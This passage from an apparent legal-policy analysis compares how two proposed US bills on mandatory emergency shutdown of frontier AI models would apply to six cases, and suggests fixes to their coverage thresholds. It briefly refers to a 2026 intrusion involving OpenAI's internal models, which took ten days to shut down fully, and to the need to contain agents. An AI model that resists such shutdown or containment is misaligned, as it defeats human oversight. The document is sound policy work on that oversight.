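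Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI to finance and medicine. American law regulates drugs one at a time, and a maker's later actions do not normally make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of banking law regulates the bank itself. A hosted AI model is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on monitoring, security and updates for as long as people use it.

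"Frontier AI Developers and the Case for Mandatory Emergency Controls" addresses the objection that companies might split their research between subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. It argues that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers at the frontier, any such split would be obvious. This answer is convincing, provided that the law includes a rule for counting commonly controlled companies together.

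The other objection is harder to answer. If dangerous abilities spread widely, a company far below $1 billion could train a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the biggest developers would still pose distinctive risks, so a law aimed at them would still be needed even if it was no longer enough. They admit they have no very good answer to the risk from smaller companies, beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

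A spending test also has practical weaknesses. A company that develops robots, chips and language models would have to divide its research budget among them, and might choose a split that keeps it below the threshold. A plan to spend $1 billion is harder to prove than past spending, although contracts for chips and data centres would be good evidence. The test would also not cover an efficient laboratory that reached the frontier for $300 million a year.

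A company test suits the capability duty better than the power to issue orders. An order has to name the model that officials want stopped, but the duty could require a covered company to know every general-purpose model it is running and be able to stop each one. After the July intrusion, OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down the last version from the family of models involved. A duty that applied only to models above a threshold might have left out some small or little-used versions.

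### Six cases

The table applies both bills, as introduced, to six cases.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra | Covered | Covered, in the highest tier |
| OpenAI's internal model behind most of the July intrusion | Probably covered, but the text is unclear | Covered if its training passed 10^26 operations |
| Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unclear | Covered on paper if its training passed 10^26 operations, but hard to enforce |
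| A well-funded laboratory with no revenue | Not covered | Covered, in the lowest tier |
| A cloud company serving another firm's model | Covered if it runs the model and earns $500 million from it | Usually not covered, but unclear if it also trains frontier models |
| A university | Exempt if the use is only academic | No exemption, but very few would reach the threshold |

**OpenAI's flagship model** is the easy case. OpenAI runs it, sells access to it and earns far more than $500 million a year. The model's training compute isn't public, but at least one model had passed 10^26 operations by 2025, so a leading model from late 2026 almost certainly passes both system tests.

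**The internal model** is harder to classify because OpenAI never offered it to anyone outside the company. The better reading is that the AI Kill Switch Act could still cover it. The Act's conditions, including the one on outside access, define which companies are covered, and OpenAI meets them through its public products. The Act then requires OpenAI to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which naturally includes an unreleased model that cost more than $100 million in computing. OpenAI's lawyers could argue, however, that "such technology" in the definition ties the company's duties to the systems it sells. The FRONTIER Act avoids this argument by explicitly mentioning internal use. To tell whether either act covers the model, an outsider would need to know how much computing it took, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

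Neither bill is limited to American companies, which matters for models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The AI Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security investigate abroad where other law allows, and the FRONTIER Act applies to anyone operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a Chinese company with American customers. The state laws also cover foreign developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

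Moonshot would fall under the AI Kill Switch Act only if it hosted the model for customers and earned $500 million from its covered systems in a year. Publishing files for download is probably not a "hosted service" or anything similar. Even if the Act covered Moonshot, American officials would struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in the United States. No one can recall the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

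The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to a laboratory with no revenue, even if it had spent $10 billion and trained a more capable model than any on sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory would have to report incidents and obey emergency orders from the day it started training above the threshold. But it would not have to register, publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, and if it never deployed a model, it would not have to publish a model report either. As a result, the commerce secretary would have no reliable way of knowing that the laboratory existed, despite having the power to stop it.

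The bills differ most on cloud companies. A cloud company that runs a copy of another firm's model, sells access through its own interface and earns $500 million from this seems to meet every condition in the AI Kill Switch Act. Covering it makes sense because it can stop its own copies faster than anyone else. If it only rents out machines and the developer runs the model on them, it is unclear whether the cloud company "operates" anything.

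The FRONTIER Act applies to companies that train models. It does not cover a company that only hosts them, unless that company knowingly helps a developer defy an order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that under New York's law, too, businesses that only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. But some cloud companies also train large models. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the secretary restrict a frontier developer's deployment of "a frontier model", without requiring the developer to have trained that model. Google could therefore receive an order about Anthropic's Claude if it served Claude to its cloud customers. This would be useful, though Congress may not have intended it.

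The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt a university that used a covered system only for research. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 have no such exemption. RAISE exempts Empire AI, New York's research computing consortium, and accredited colleges doing academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, but many could fine-tune someone else's open-weight model. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so a university that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a very large open-weight model has arguably "trained" a frontier model. California's law is clearer because it is based on how much computing the person training the model "has used, or intends to use". Congress should copy that wording, which would also protect small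 start-ups.

### Reach and danger

Revenue is a reasonable measure of how many people depend on a model, but a much weaker measure of what the model can do. A fault in a system that earns $5 billion a year will probably affect more customers than the same fault in a system that earns $5 million. However, the laboratory with no customers might have the most dangerous model in the table, and it is the only company listed that would clearly fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act while building such a model.

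The delay can be long even for a company that later succeeds. Suppose both bills have long been law, and a new company starts training a frontier model in January 2030. It has spent over $1 billion by October, when it begins selling access, and it earns $60 million a month for the rest of the year. Its revenue is $180 million in 2030 and $2 billion in 2031, so the AI Kill Switch Act would not apply until 1 January 2032, two years after training began. The FRONTIER Act would apply from the start of training. The company would become a "large" developer under that act on 1 November 2030, because the figures are assessed monthly, and would then have 90 days to publish a framework.

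Those two years include the period when an emergency control might be most useful. The well-documented attacks of 2026 all happened during training or testing, several with models that the public could not use. Established developers would probably be covered at that stage because of their other products, but a newcomer would not be, and it is likely to have less experience containing agents.

Supporters of a revenue threshold can fairly argue that it is easy to check. An auditor can confirm a group's total revenue without understanding how a neural network works, and the company knows by January whether it qualifies. SB 53 asks the Department of Technology to favour definitions with these qualities. The argument is stronger for the state laws than for the AI Kill Switch Act, because the Act's test depends on revenue from particular technology.

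They can also say that officials could correct a poorly drawn definition at the next yearly update. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could lower the revenue figure or drop the condition on outside access. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, explain why this may be difficult. Agencies can change rules more easily than Congress can change statutes, but a rule normally can't override a definition in the statute, and courts now defer less to agencies' readings of the law. The Act expressly tells the department to update its definitions, which strengthens the department's position. But a company that became subject to the law because the department had deleted one of Congress's three conditions would probably still sue.

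The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the revenue and spending thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If a low-budget laboratory below those thresholds turned out to be dangerous, officials could still issue an emergency order but could not require the laboratory to hire an auditor.

### Possible repairs

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act but notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion and still avoid the top tier because it had no revenue. He would put a developer in the top tier if it met either the revenue test or the spending test.

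King's change would close the gap, but it would also put some companies in the top tier that hardly belong there. For example, a supermarket chain with $5 billion in sales would qualify by training a single model just above the threshold. Using spending alone would be better, because it would cover the laboratory with no revenue and leave the supermarket in the lowest tier until it had a serious AI programme.

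King also suggests that a model could qualify based on its scores on authoritative tests of dangerous abilities. The Center for Data Innovation similarly wants Congress to have the government's AI testing centre develop a definition based on capabilities, partly because separate legal definitions may diverge over time. Capability tests could supplement a spending criterion but not replace it, because someone has to know a model exists before testing it.

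The most useful change to the AI Kill Switch Act would be to drop revenue as a condition for the basic duty. Any company that trained a model above the system threshold would have to be able to stop the model from the first day of training, whether or not the company had customers. This would add little cost to a project that already needed $100 million in computing. Revenue or spending could then determine which companies needed outside audits and regular inspections, which are much more expensive.

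The Act should keep its coverage of companies that host other firms' models, because the FRONTIER Act largely lacks such coverage. It is also the most practical way to deal with Kimi K3.1 Pro. American officials have little power over Moonshot, but they could order an American cloud company to stop serving the model. Under the present revenue condition, they could do so only if the cloud company earned $500 million from its covered systems. A lower threshold for hosts, perhaps based on how many specialised chips they use to run such models, would cover more of the important copies, though not those people run on their own hardware.
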